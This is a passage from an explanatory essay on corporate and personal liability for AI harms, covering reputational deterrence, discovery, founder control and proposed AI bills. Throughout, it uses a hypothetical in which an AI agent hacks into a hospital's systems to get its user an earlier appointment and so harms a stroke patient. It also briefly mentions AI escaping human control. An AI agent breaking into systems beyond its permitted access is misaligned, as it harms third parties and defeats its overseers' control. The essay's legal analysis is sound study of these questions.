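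Coffee's remedy depends on shareholders who can put pressure on managers. In 1981 he proposed that a convicted company should pay in new shares, issued to a fund for crime victims. This "equity fine" would spare workers and customers. It would also reduce the value of managers' stock options and make the company easier to take over, which managers fear. In 2021 he added that institutions now hold so much stock that shareholders are no longer powerless. But Anthropic's founders could ignore a takeover bid or a shareholder revolt more easily than most managers. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that new shares will not dilute their votes, and that the company warned that the voting structure could make an unwanted takeover harder. An equity fine would make the founders poorer without threatening their control.

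Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also controls a majority of his company's votes. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18bn to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The article says Meta had for years resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings. Some of the shareholders who would bear the cost had foreseen the problem but couldn't make the company act. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, also concentrated power in Elon Musk when it listed its shares, according to the same article.

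Founder control can also protect safety work. Shareholders focused on the next quarter may want safety tests skipped, and a founder with a majority of the votes can refuse. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that a system was safe and not to give in to business or political pressure. Anthropic has warned investors that its structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests. If its leaders keep Amodei's promise, they will run tests that no damages award would have justified, but the prospect of paying damages may do little to correct their judgment if it is poor.

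The founders don't control the whole board, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. But the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need an independent nominating committee. The company has put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

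### When a board rewrites the bonus

The obvious reply is that the board could pay the manager's $500,000 bonus only once she has completed the tests. She would then have no reason to skip them, and the company would gain $20m without paying her more.

Making her repay the bonus after an accident would be much less effective. Testing lowers the chance of an accident by four percentage points, so it would save her only $20,000 in expected repayments. Adding her $20,000 share of the company's gain brings her total benefit from testing to $40,000, compared with a bonus of $500,000. The board therefore has to reward the precaution itself, so it must know before the launch which precautions matter.

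Companies sometimes change staff incentives after a scandal. The Mead Corporation pleaded no contest to price-fixing in 1976 and apparently reconsidered how it motivated its middle managers. Coffee, whose source was a newspaper, didn't report whether the managers' conduct improved. He accepted that a company is better placed than the state to detect misconduct by its staff, but found little sign that large companies discipline their senior executives. He concluded that the law has to target both the company and the individual.

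If the company expects to pay for only 40% of the harm, the tests cost it more than they save, so a bonus for launching early serves the shareholders well and the board has no reason to rewrite it. Coffee made the same point about crime, arguing that a company that still expects to profit overall will regard an employee who gets caught as unlucky, and may dismiss him without monitoring his successor any better.

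Competition can have the same effect even when every victim gets paid. If a six-week delay would also cost the company $30m in profits because customers went to a rival, testing would leave it $10m worse off, and a board that cares only about profit would keep the launch bonus. Much of that $30m isn't a loss to society, since the customers still get an agent from someone else.

The directors also have to be willing to overrule the person who wants to launch. That is easier if they don't owe their seats to that person and they hear from the safety team directly. At Anthropic, the four directors the trust elects could outvote the other three. At a company whose founder can elect the whole board, directors who insisted on the tests might lose their seats.

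## The view that the lawsuit deters more than the award

A lawsuit can cost a developer more than the damages. Before the hospital case settles, the stroke patient's lawyers may obtain the safety team's report and question the chief executive about it under oath. Hospitals that read about the report may buy their agents from another developer. Some scholars think companies fear this exposure, and the burden of litigation, more than the award. A developer might therefore have a reason to take care even if it could pay the patient out of a morning's revenue.

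Ramakrishnan quotes Brian Fitzpatrick, who wrote in a 2019 book on class actions that several empirical studies had found that the risk of reputational harm from litigation deters companies more effectively than the money they lose in court. But one of the works Fitzpatrick cites is about criminal fraud. A company that defrauds its own customers probably has more to fear from their reaction than one whose product hurts a stranger.

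### How a document can cost a company its customers

Reputational deterrence works through the business, staff, investment or standing that a company or person can lose when their conduct becomes known. In *Law and Reputation* (2020), Shapira explains how damning news can raise a company's costs. Investors and lenders who now think its internal controls are poor want better terms, and customers, suppliers and employees become warier of dealing with it. A company that foresees these costs has a reason to behave well.

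Shapira divides the process into four steps, which he calls revelation, diffusion, certification and attribution. In the hospital case, discovery would reveal the safety team's report by forcing the developer to give it to the patient's lawyers. If the lawyers filed it in open court, journalists could spread it. Shapira examined the investigations that won Pulitzer Prizes over twenty years and found that most had legal material, such as court documents or regulators' reports, as their key source. Readers also have to believe the report, and they are more likely to trust a document from a court file than an anonymous leak. Finally, they have to attribute the break-in to a lasting fault in the company.

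That last step explains why some companies survive terrible news. Shapira (2016), in *Reputation Through Litigation*, describes a study of airline crashes by Mitchell and Maloney. An airline's share price fell when the *Wall Street Journal* attributed the crash to the airline's own failures, such as poor maintenance, but not when it blamed the weather or a mistake by airport staff. The newspaper identified the right cause in 41 of 42 crashes, which Shapira thinks was partly because official reports were prompt and authoritative. Outsiders who have no such reports depend more on what a lawsuit uncovers. In the hospital case, the safety team's report would show that the break-in was more like a crash caused by poor maintenance than one caused by bad weather.

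### When a lawsuit corrects or confuses the first impression

Lawsuits are seldom how the public first learns of misconduct. Shapira cites a database of 1,099 cases of financial misconduct in which filing a class action helped reveal the wrongdoing in only 73, or less than 7%. More often, people already know what happened and use the lawsuit to find out how it happened, including what senior managers knew and when. Shapira compares this to getting a second opinion.

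In 1996 several toddlers fell ill after drinking contaminated apple juice made by Odwalla, a company with a reputation for social responsibility. Its managers said they could not have foreseen the contamination, and many customers believed them. The plaintiffs' lawyers then obtained internal documents showing that the managers had known of the danger and ignored warnings. Odwalla's reputation suffered badly, even though the case settled before trial.

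Litigation can also clear a company. In the 1980s the television programme *60 Minutes* used a fabricated demonstration in a report that Audi's cars accelerated by themselves, and Audi's reputation in America collapsed. Under cross-examination, the driver featured in the broadcast admitted telling a police officer that she had mistaken the accelerator for the brake. Federal investigators also concluded that the cars did not accelerate by themselves, and Audi quoted their report in newspaper advertisements.

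In 2010 Polinsky and Shavell used the Odwalla and Audi cases to argue that customers already punish unsafe products, so the law could do without product liability for widely sold ones. Shapira draws the opposite conclusion because customers misjudged both companies until legal proceedings and official investigations gave them better information. Abolishing liability might therefore weaken reputational deterrence too. The prospect of discovery also discourages lying. Crisis consultants warn companies that a false denial may be exposed when the other side reads their emails.

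The amount a company pays is a poor guide to what happens to its reputation. The investment bank Salomon Brothers paid $290m in the early 1990s to settle a case over its trading, and its share price rose. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had blamed the violations on individual excess and praised the new management. Bankers Trust won a series of court battles, but the litigation exposed a culture of taking advantage of clients and badly damaged the bank's reputation.

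A court can even help a company blame people who have left. In 2005 a Delaware judge cleared Disney's directors of wrongdoing over a $140m severance package for its former president, Michael Ovitz, but strongly criticised six people, all of whom had left the company or were leaving. Disney announced strong earnings on the day of the judgment, and newspapers reported the two events together as good news. Shapira argues that criticism of a departing manager can persuade outsiders that the problem is leaving too. An AI developer could likewise blame a head of product who had resigned, even if it kept the bonus scheme that had rewarded her for launching early.

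### The burden of litigation

Procedural deterrence works through the burdens of a lawsuit, whatever the award. Once the developer can reasonably expect the stroke patient to sue, it has to preserve relevant documents, which may mean turning off the automatic deletion of emails and logs. In discovery, its staff have to search those records and hand over what the patient's lawyers are entitled to see. The lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before trial, in depositions. Federal rules normally limit each deposition to one seven-hour day, but a witness may spend much longer preparing. Many courts protect senior executives from being deposed if they have no personal knowledge of the dispute. The chief executive in the hospital case would struggle to claim that protection because she made the decision herself.

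A court can also issue an injunction, such as an order to withdraw the agent, which could cost the developer more than the patient's damages. But a claimant usually has to show that he faces future harm, which is difficult for someone whose injury came from a single break-in. In a settlement, the developer might agree to have an outside firm test each new agent before release, which a jury awarding damages could not require.

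Unlike damages, some of these burdens fall on the people who made the decision. A chief executive has to give her own testimony, even if an insurer pays the damages. Shapira argues that directors have little reason to fear paying out of their own pockets but do fear having their conduct exposed in discovery and criticised by an expert judge.

But careful companies bear these burdens too. A developer that ran every sensible test may spend longer in discovery than one that ran none, because it has more documents to search. The burden therefore encourages care mainly when care prevents the accident, and with it the lawsuit. In the testing example, the tests reduce the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. If every accident led to a suit that took up 40 days of the chief executive's time, testing would save her 1.6 days on average, which is a weak reason to delay a launch by six weeks. The incentive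 is much stronger for the developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, since even a very rare fault might injure someone every month and keep the company's executives in litigation almost permanently.

### Secret settlements, arbitration and early dismissal

Exposure deters only if the public learns something, and the parties may prefer to keep the facts private. Shapira criticises the SEC for settling quickly with large companies for large sums while releasing little information that could damage them. The agency gets an impressive figure to announce and the company avoids embarrassment, but the public learns less about what went wrong. The stroke patient might make a similar bargain, because he needs money for his care and the developer may pay him more to keep the safety team's report confidential.

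Managers may settle a case that the company would have done better to fight, because a trial might damage their own reputations. Shapira notes that a common form of insurance lets them settle without paying anything themselves. Fear of exposure may make an executive careful before a launch, but after an accident it gives her a reason to spend the company's money on a settlement that keeps the facts from coming out.

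A settlement can come too late to hide the evidence. In a discrimination case against the oil company Texaco, a tape containing racial slurs emerged in discovery. The press reported on it, and the company's reputation suffered. Shapira cites a study by Selmi in which investors reacted differently to discrimination suits with similar outcomes, depending on what had become public before the settlement.

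Arbitration sends a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court, usually without a public record. Companies often combine it with a ban on class actions, so each customer has to bring a separate claim. Shapira accepts that arbitration may save money for a company and its investors, but argues that it deprives everyone else of information about how companies behave. A user who accepts terms of service with an arbitration clause may lose the right to sue in open court. The stroke patient never accepted any terms, so the clause generally wouldn't bind him.

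A judge can also dismiss a claim before discovery starts. Ramakrishnan thinks courts may need to do this often in AI cases, because the threat of litigation could otherwise stop developers from releasing useful capabilities. But the developer would then not have to hand over its documents, so readers might have no way of checking the complaint's allegations, even though the complaint would usually remain public. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, the family of a teenager who killed himself alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week, while OpenAI says it tested thoroughly.

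The liability rule also affects how much lawsuits reveal. Under negligence, a victim has to show what the company did wrong, so his lawyers investigate its decisions. Strict liability gives them less reason to. Ramakrishnan nevertheless wants to let juries infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when that behaviour is outrageous, such as encouraging a user to kill himself. He thinks it unfair to make an injured person carry out an expensive investigation for the public's benefit. He also expects lawyers to keep looking for evidence of wrongdoing, since punitive damages depend on it and juries tend to award more for pain and suffering when a company has behaved badly. If he is right, Weil's proposal for strict liability would reduce the information lawsuits produce but not eliminate it.

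### How investors react to fraud and pollution

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) gives the best-known estimate of reputational losses. The paper covers all 585 companies that federal authorities began enforcement actions against between 1978 and 2002 for misstating their accounts, and follows the cases until November 2005. Regulators or courts imposed fines or civil settlements on the company in 231 cases. Legal penalties averaged $23.5m per company.

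On average, companies lost 38% of their market value when news of the misconduct came out. Part of that loss is simply a correction, because investors had been relying on false accounts. Karpoff and colleagues estimated how much the shares would have been worth with honest accounts, then subtracted this correction and the expected legal penalties from the total loss. They attributed the rest to reputation, meaning the profits investors expected the company to lose through lower sales and dearer financing. For a company worth $1bn, the average figures work out roughly as follows:

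| Part of the loss | Share of the total | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the false accounts | 24.5% | $93m |
| Expected legal penalties | 8.8% | $33m |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | $253m |

The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. But it was calculated by subtracting the other two parts from the total loss, so it includes any error in estimating them. For example, if investors took the fraud as a sign of some other weakness in the business, the method would count the resulting loss as lost reputation. The companies had also all been caught, and Karpoff and colleagues say they can't judge whether the penalties were large enough without knowing how many others escaped. The study also measured the effect of news about misconduct from many sources, and only 39% of the enforcement actions had an associated class action, so the figures don't show how much a private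 lawsuit adds.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly used a similar method in 2005 to study environmental violations, with very different results. According to Shapira, research by Karpoff and his co-authors found that companies suffered little or no reputational harm when they polluted the environment or bribed officials in developing countries.

The likely reason is that customers and investors mostly look after themselves. An investor who learns that a company lied about its profits can't trust its next set of accounts, and a supplier may doubt that the company will pay its bills. Someone who buys paint from a factory that pollutes a river gets the same paint as before. People who live downstream have a grievance, but they may not do business with the factory. Reputation therefore gives them little protection, so the size of the legal penalty matters more.

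### Harm to users and harm to strangers

If the same pattern holds for AI, developers will lose more business over harm to users than over harm to strangers. A parent who reads that a chatbot encouraged a child to hurt himself may cancel her own child's account. In the hospital case, the user got the earlier appointment he wanted for his mother. Other users may feel sorry for the stroke patient, but they have little reason to think the agent will serve them badly, and some may be impressed by what it can do.

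Some customers would still worry about harm to strangers. A business that uses the agent may fear that the next victim will sue it along with the developer. A hospital won't want to buy software from a company whose agents break into hospitals. An engineer might resign because she is ashamed of what happened to the patient, but Shapira distinguishes such moral reactions from reputational ones. People who shame a company accept some harm to themselves to punish it, whereas a customer who leaves an unreliable supplier acts in her own interest.

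Karpoff and colleagues also found larger reputational losses at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, understandings that the other side can't readily enforce in court. AI developers probably rely on them heavily, since customers can't easily check how a company handles their conversations or how hard it looked for faults. This too suggests a strong reaction when a developer betrays its own users.

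Arbitration further weakens the lawsuit's deterrent effect because it can keep users' claims out of court, and those claims would worry other customers most. The stroke patient can sue in public, but fewer customers may care about what his lawyers find.

Even a modest reputational loss can change what is best for the company. In the version of the testing example where 40% of harms lead to a paid claim, the tests cost $20m and save only $16m in damages. If each paid claim also cost the company $250m in lost business, the tests would save another $4m and break even.

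But the company would bear that loss too, so it may do little to change the manager's mind. Suppose each $1bn in damages came with $7.5bn in lost business, roughly the ratio Karpoff and colleagues found for fraud. Testing would then leave the company $116m better off. The manager, who owns 0.1% of the company, would gain $116,000, still far less than her $500,000 launch bonus. Her personal exposure alone would outweigh the bonus only if each paid claim cost her more than about $31m in future earnings. The board could change her bonus, and a large reputational loss would give it more reason to do so.

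### The incentive not to know

Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from investigating their own models, and this warning applies especially to a view that relies on exposure. A company can cite its tests as proof of care, but the same tests may also support punitive damages if they show that it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan adds that companies would have some reason to avoid bad news even without lawsuits, since it can damage their reputation and attract public scrutiny.

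A reputational loss can reverse the incentive to test. In the earlier case where a damning report let every victim win, testing still lowered expected damages from $20m to $10m. If publication of the report also cost the company $1bn in lost business, an accident after testing would cost it $2bn. With a 1% chance of an accident, the expected loss would be $20m, the same as without testing, so the company would gain nothing from the tests even if they were free.

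The calculation holds only if the report is damning, which depends partly on what the company does with it. A developer that delays the launch and fixes the fault can show a jury the same report as evidence that it took care. The danger is greatest where managers expect to launch regardless of the test results.

Liability can also influence how a developer releases a model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can log what users do, and victims of a cyberattack may later use the logs to trace the attack. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, victims will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan observes that this difficulty gives the developer a reason to publish the weights even when that is the riskier option. Under negligence, the developer must at least consider that a jury may find this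 choice careless, a deterrent that strict liability lacks.

He considers the problem especially serious for AI. Makers of cars, chemicals and many consumer goods face regulators that can require tests or disclosure, while frontier developers have faced no comparable regulation. Society also depends on these few companies to discover dangers that nobody yet understands well, such as a system escaping human control. A law that makes them less inclined to look for such dangers could therefore do great harm.

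### Making ignorance more expensive

One reply is that failing to test can be negligent. If a reasonable developer would have checked whether its agent broke into other people's systems, a developer's failure to run any tests is evidence against it. The victim still has to prove that testing would have prevented the injury, and Weil argues that this may be very hard with systems as opaque as AI models. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Under this rule, a developer that skipped the tests could not easily escape liability by arguing that nobody knows what they would have found.

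Legislatures could also make concealment more expensive. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that harms someone and failed to discover and disclose the incident, or didn't take reasonable steps to do so. He also suggests them for a developer that didn't regularly employ competent, independent investigators. Like Arlen and Kraakman's composite regime, these rules would make a company that looks for problems pay less than one that doesn't. But a developer would owe the extra damages only after losing a case, so one that hid an incident well enough might never pay them. Independent investigators would make hiding an incident harder if the developer couldn't choose what they examined or suppress what they found.

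Mandatory disclosure doesn't depend on a victim winning a lawsuit. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to have and disclose safety procedures for the gravest risks, including serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human involvement. A victim could compare the published procedure with what the company did. But both laws focus on catastrophic harm, so a developer could comply and still know little about the more ordinary ways its agents injure people.

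Also, if a company loses documents it should have kept for a lawsuit, a judge can sometimes let the jury assume that they were unfavourable to the company, which lawyers call an adverse inference. For electronic records, the US federal rules allow this only if the company intended to deprive its opponent of them. The EU's revised directive helps victims more, since it presumes that a product is defective when the developer disobeys an order to disclose evidence. But a developer that never ran the tests has destroyed nothing and has no results to disclose. An adverse inference would help against such a developer only if the law first required it to run certain tests and keep the results.

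Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant. He wants the law to require developers to investigate the risks of their models before anyone is hurt, and to give government officials or independent firms the power to check that developers do so competently.

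## The view that decision-makers should pay themselves

The chief executive in the hospital case may have some bad weeks during discovery, but she keeps her bonus and her shares. Supporters of personal liability want the law to take something from her that her employer can't replace, such as her own money, her right to run an AI company or, in the worst cases, her freedom.

### The case for personal liability

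The main argument is that she could have prevented the harm. She had the test results and needed only to wait six weeks, while most of the shareholders who bear the cost had never heard of the tests. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues from his experience as a co-founder of Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements. He recalls that his legal responsibility for the supplements kept him awake at night. It made him look for dangers that weren't on any checklist, and insist on hearing about problems before his staff could downplay them. One successful founder's memory is weak evidence, though he now invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he is asking for a burden on companies he partly owns.

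Personal liability can also deter people when the company can't pay, because its chief executive can still lose her savings or go to prison. The penalty can be smaller than the harm as long as it outweighs what she gains by being careless.

The size of that penalty depends on what triggers it. In the testing example, the manager gains $480,000 by skipping the tests, and one launch in twenty without them leads to an accident. If the law fines her only after an accident, the fine has to exceed $9.6m to deter her. Few managers own that much, so most would be judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay the full amount and would be indifferent to the part beyond their assets. If a regulator instead inspects half of all launches and fines any manager who skipped a required test, whether or not anyone got hurt, a fine of just over $960,000 is enough.

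Penalties for skipping a precaution can therefore be much smaller than penalties for causing a disaster. But somebody has to decide in advance which tests to require, and Weil's case for liability rests on how hard that is for AI. Neither fine would trouble a founder with $20bn, who would have more to fear from prison or a ban on running the company.

### Existing forms of personal liability

American and British law already make some executives personally liable, though often for matters far from AI.

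| Form of liability | Trigger | Sanction | Can the company or an insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct participation in a tort | The officer committed, ordered or approved the wrongful act | Damages to the victim | Usually either |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | The company broke a public-welfare law, and the officer had the power to prevent or correct it | Fine or prison | Sometimes the fine, never the prison term |
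| UK Senior Managers Regime | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area, and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it | Fine, public censure or ban | Legal costs, but not the fine |
| Federal Trade Commission order naming an executive | He took part in an unlawful practice or had authority to control it | Duties that can follow him to later jobs | No fine unless he breaks the order |
| Clawback at a US-listed company | The company corrects its accounts | Return of the excess bonus | Only insurance the executive buys herself |
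| Delaware's Caremark duty | A director or officer failed in bad faith to set up or monitor controls | Damages to the company | An insurer can, but not the company |

Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026) write in *Corporate Governance 2026* that American officers and directors are normally safe from personal liability unless they are directly involved in wrongdoing or completely neglect supervision. Approving a dangerous plan can count as involvement. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the directors of a Californian condominium association knew about crime there but ordered a resident to disconnect lights she had put up outside her home. An intruder attacked her that night. California's highest court let her sue the directors personally, though she had to show that a prudent person who knew what they knew would have acted differently. The head of product who read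 the test results and approved the release is in a similar position. Some suits against OpenAI name its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine is much stricter. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president over mislabelled and adulterated drugs, although he had no personal part in shipping them. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rodents in a warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Its president, John Park, said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation, but not by showing only that he didn't know about it.

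Park's fine was $250. Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company linked to a salmonella outbreak, each received three months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. The doctrine also applies to makers of supplements like Nutrafol, because the same food and drug law governs them. It doesn't apply to the release of an AI model as such, because Congress hasn't passed a comparable safety law for AI.

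Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires a written statement of the areas each senior manager answers for before anything goes wrong. To penalize a manager, the regulator has to prove that she didn't take reasonable steps in one of those areas. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that failed immediately, and many couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65m. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to ensure that the bank properly supervised the supplier behind the move. This case is closer to a premature AI release than the case of rats in a warehouse is, but Abarca's fine was only about one six-hundredth of the bank's.

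The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer-protection agency, took a different approach with Drizly, an alcohol-delivery company, by naming its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, in its order as well as the company. In 2020 a hacker had obtained data on about 2.5 million Drizly customers, two years after an earlier incident exposed weaknesses in its security. Rellas paid no fine, but under the order, which became final in January 2023, he has to set up a security programme if he takes charge of another business that holds data on more than 25,000 people. A similar order could require the chief executive in the hospital case to use outside testers at the next AI company she ran, so she couldn't avoid the requirement by changing jobs.

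Clawbacks make executives return pay they have already received. Under American stock-exchange rules in force since 2023, a listed company that corrects its accounts must recover any bonus that the corrected figures don't justify, even from an executive who did nothing wrong. A dangerous launch wouldn't trigger the rule, because the sales figures behind the bonus would still be accurate. British banking rules come closer to covering such a case, since they provide for clawback after a serious failure of risk management. But a clawback can't take more than the executive received, and the small chance of having to repay a bonus did little to deter the manager in the testing example.

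The Caremark duty, from a 1996 Delaware case, requires directors and officers to maintain a system of internal controls. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, explains that they are largely safe from liability unless they "utterly" failed to set up controls or "consciously" failed to monitor them. Delaware's courts have been more open to such claims since *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. Shareholders alleged that its board had no system for overseeing food safety, a risk central to the business. Petrin thinks claims about AI may likewise be easier to bring where AI is central to a company's business, but Delaware's courts haven't yet tested this.

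In the hospital case, the developer had a safety team that ran tests and reported the results, so it had not utterly failed to set up controls. Shareholders would have to prove that the executives consciously ignored the report. Any damages would go to the company, not to the stroke patient. Such suits can also end in a settlement, as one against Meta's directors did in 2025.

Petrin also describes how company liability can lead to personal liability. After a jury found that Meta and YouTube had deliberately designed addictive platforms, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what the two companies' boards would do about it. Directors can't ignore a clear warning that their company is hurting people, such as a verdict against it. The first stroke patient's lawsuit might therefore do little to the executives personally but make a second launch of the same kind much harder for them to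 defend.

### Bills and proposals for AI

Two bills announced in Congress in the autumn of 2026 would add criminal penalties. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or try to get around a ban on superintelligent AI or a pause on advanced AI development. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals outside companies if they violate the law recklessly. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* adds that employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

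These penalties are for breaking the rules, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers of some advanced models would need approval from a new federal department before release. If the hospital agent were one of those models, the chief executive would risk prison by launching it without approval, even if it never broke into anything. If the department approved the agent and it then postponed the stroke patient's appointment, the chief executive might have committed no offence under the bill. The bill was still in committee in November, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation.

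The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October, fits the hospital case better. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they didn't put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The safety team's report would be strong evidence of that knowledge.

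Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly or face prison, while Hawley spoke mainly of companies being liable for the damage. The developer is normally a company, which can't go to prison. Unless the law also makes officers liable for the developer's offence, prosecutors would have to show that the chief executive committed it or helped to commit it.

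Other proposals leave the cost with the company. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, describes civil suits meant to give developers a reason to design safer products. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law that would make developers strictly liable for disasters, such as 100 deaths or $1bn of property damage. The law would also bar contracts that make smaller businesses indemnify a frontier developer. The summary contains no comparable limit on developers indemnifying their own executives.

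Tsetis would hold leaders liable for releasing a system they knew posed serious risks, for underfunding safety teams or ignoring their warnings, or for hiding problems from regulators and the public. He doesn't say whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

### Ignorance and excessive caution

A rule that punishes an executive only for what she knew is fairer to her, but it gives her a reason not to learn about risks. She might ask the safety team to brief someone else or to put less in writing. An executive who fears prison has a stronger motive to stay ignorant than a company that fears damages.

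The Park standard largely removes this motive because it depends on what the officer had the power to correct. The Hawley–Murphy bill falls in between, since it also covers developers that had reason to know. Legislators can also make it harder for officers to stay ignorant. Fontenot and colleagues describe a Californian law that requires large frontier developers to have a process for whistleblowers and to share whistleblowers' disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except those the report concerns. A chief executive who had received such a report could hardly claim that she had not been told.

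Personal liability may also make executives too cautious, because they receive only a small share of a useful product's benefits but would bear all of a personal penalty. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of the company and gets no launch bonus. Her agent has passed every sensible test but still has a 1% chance of causing an accident, and releasing it would earn the company $80m after expected damages. Her share is $80,000. If she faced a $9.6m fine for any accident, her expected fine would be $96,000, so she would cancel a launch that benefits almost everyone. Most people also dislike a small chance of ruin, so a lower fine might stop her.

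Supporters can answer that an executive should be liable only if she was careless. If she ran the tests, she would then pay nothing unless a court made a mistake. To guard against that, she might still order tests that add little safety but would look good to a jury. A list of named duties reduces this problem because she can check before the launch that she has complied.

The fear of losing able people has shaped American company law. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's highest court held directors personally liable for approving a merger without informing themselves adequately. The next year, Delaware let companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, amid worries that insurance was becoming scarce and good directors would refuse to serve. It extended much of this protection to senior officers in 2022. The exemption doesn't cover bad faith, which is one reason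 Caremark claims require so much proof. It also protects directors only against claims by the company and its shareholders, so it wouldn't stop the stroke patient from suing someone who took part in the wrong.

AI developers could lose staff in the same way, and the people who left might be the most careful ones. A candidate for head of safety who understands the danger may decline a job that could send her to prison, while one who thinks accidents are nearly impossible accepts it. Higher pay would attract more candidates, but not necessarily careful ones.

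### Which person should answer for a model

A company under investigation may try to blame someone junior. An engineer who disabled a safeguard has left a record of it, while the executive who told everyone to hurry may have left none. The engineer is also less able to afford a long defence.

The usual reply is to limit liability to senior officers and fix their duties in advance, as the Senior Managers Regime does. An AI law could make one named officer responsible for completing the required tests and another for reporting incidents, with the chief executive signing each release. But companies can manipulate titles. The criminologist John Braithwaite, who interviewed pharmaceutical executives for a 1984 book, found that some American companies had what insiders called a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". An AI developer could give a head of safety the legal duty to prevent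 accidents but no power to delay a launch. Under the Park standard, that officer could argue she was powerless, and prosecutors could pursue the executive who overruled her.

A model's behaviour may be harder to connect to any one person. Nobody at the developer told the agent to break into a hospital. That behaviour may have come from training data that one team chose, rewards that another team designed and instructions that a customer wrote. California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy, in force since January 2026, doesn't solve this. A defendant can still dispute whether its conduct caused the harm and whether the harm was foreseeable, according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

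Petrin expects this difficulty to grow. Outside strict liability, the law has traditionally held companies liable by finding a person who did wrong and attributing that wrong to the company, and in Britain and Canada this is the only route. As AI systems act with less human involvement, courts may find no such person, so the claim against the company would fail. Some American courts already avoid this problem by combining what several employees did or knew, even if none of them did wrong individually. Petrin would go further by giving the company its own duty to use AI safely, so that a victim could win by showing that the organisation as a whole fell below a reasonable standard.

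In *Corporate Accountability for AI*, Petrin argues that the law should judge managers mainly as stewards who must make sure the company has proper systems and controls, and much less on their own contributions to particular decisions. He thinks AI may eventually become so capable that it makes little sense for a human to have the final word, and he wonders whether managers' personal liability will remain relevant at all. He presents this as a long-run possibility, and for now he doesn't think AI requires company law to be completely rethought.

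Petrin's argument is strong where a harm emerges from many small choices. It is weaker in the hospital case, because the victim doesn't need to know why the agent learned to hack. The safety team had found the hacking, and two identifiable people released the agent anyway. A law aimed at the release decision avoids much of the tracing problem. Petrin's stewards resemble the senior managers in the British regime, who can face fines for failing to maintain proper controls. He and the moderate supporters of personal liability could agree on most of an executive's duties but disagree about whether she should pay for neglecting them.

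Executives who use AI to make decisions may create another problem. Suppose the chief executive had read only an AI-generated summary of the safety report, and the summary had omitted the break-ins. Petrin discusses a 2026 Australian decision, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier*, in which the court accepted that directors may use AI to help them through their papers, but must still read and question the papers themselves. They also can't use the amount of reading as an excuse. On that approach, a faulty summary wouldn't automatically protect her.

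### When the company pays anyway

Indemnification can undo the deterrent effect of a personal penalty, so the law needs rules about who may pay it. Britain bans firms from paying a senior manager's fine but lets them cover her legal costs, which protects innocent managers who need a lawyer. Delaware bars a company from covering what a director owes it in a derivative suit but lets an insurer pay, so the effect of a Caremark judgment depends partly on what insurers agree to cover.

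Even under a complete ban on reimbursing fines, a company can pay a manager beforehand for the risk of being fined. In the version of the testing example where a rival would win customers during the delay, testing leaves the company $10m worse off, and the manager gains about $510,000 by skipping the tests. If a regulator inspects half of all launches and fines managers who skipped the tests $2m, skipping them costs her $1m on average, so she runs them. But if the company raised her bonus for an on-time launch by $600,000, she would skip the tests again, and the company would still gain more than $9m.

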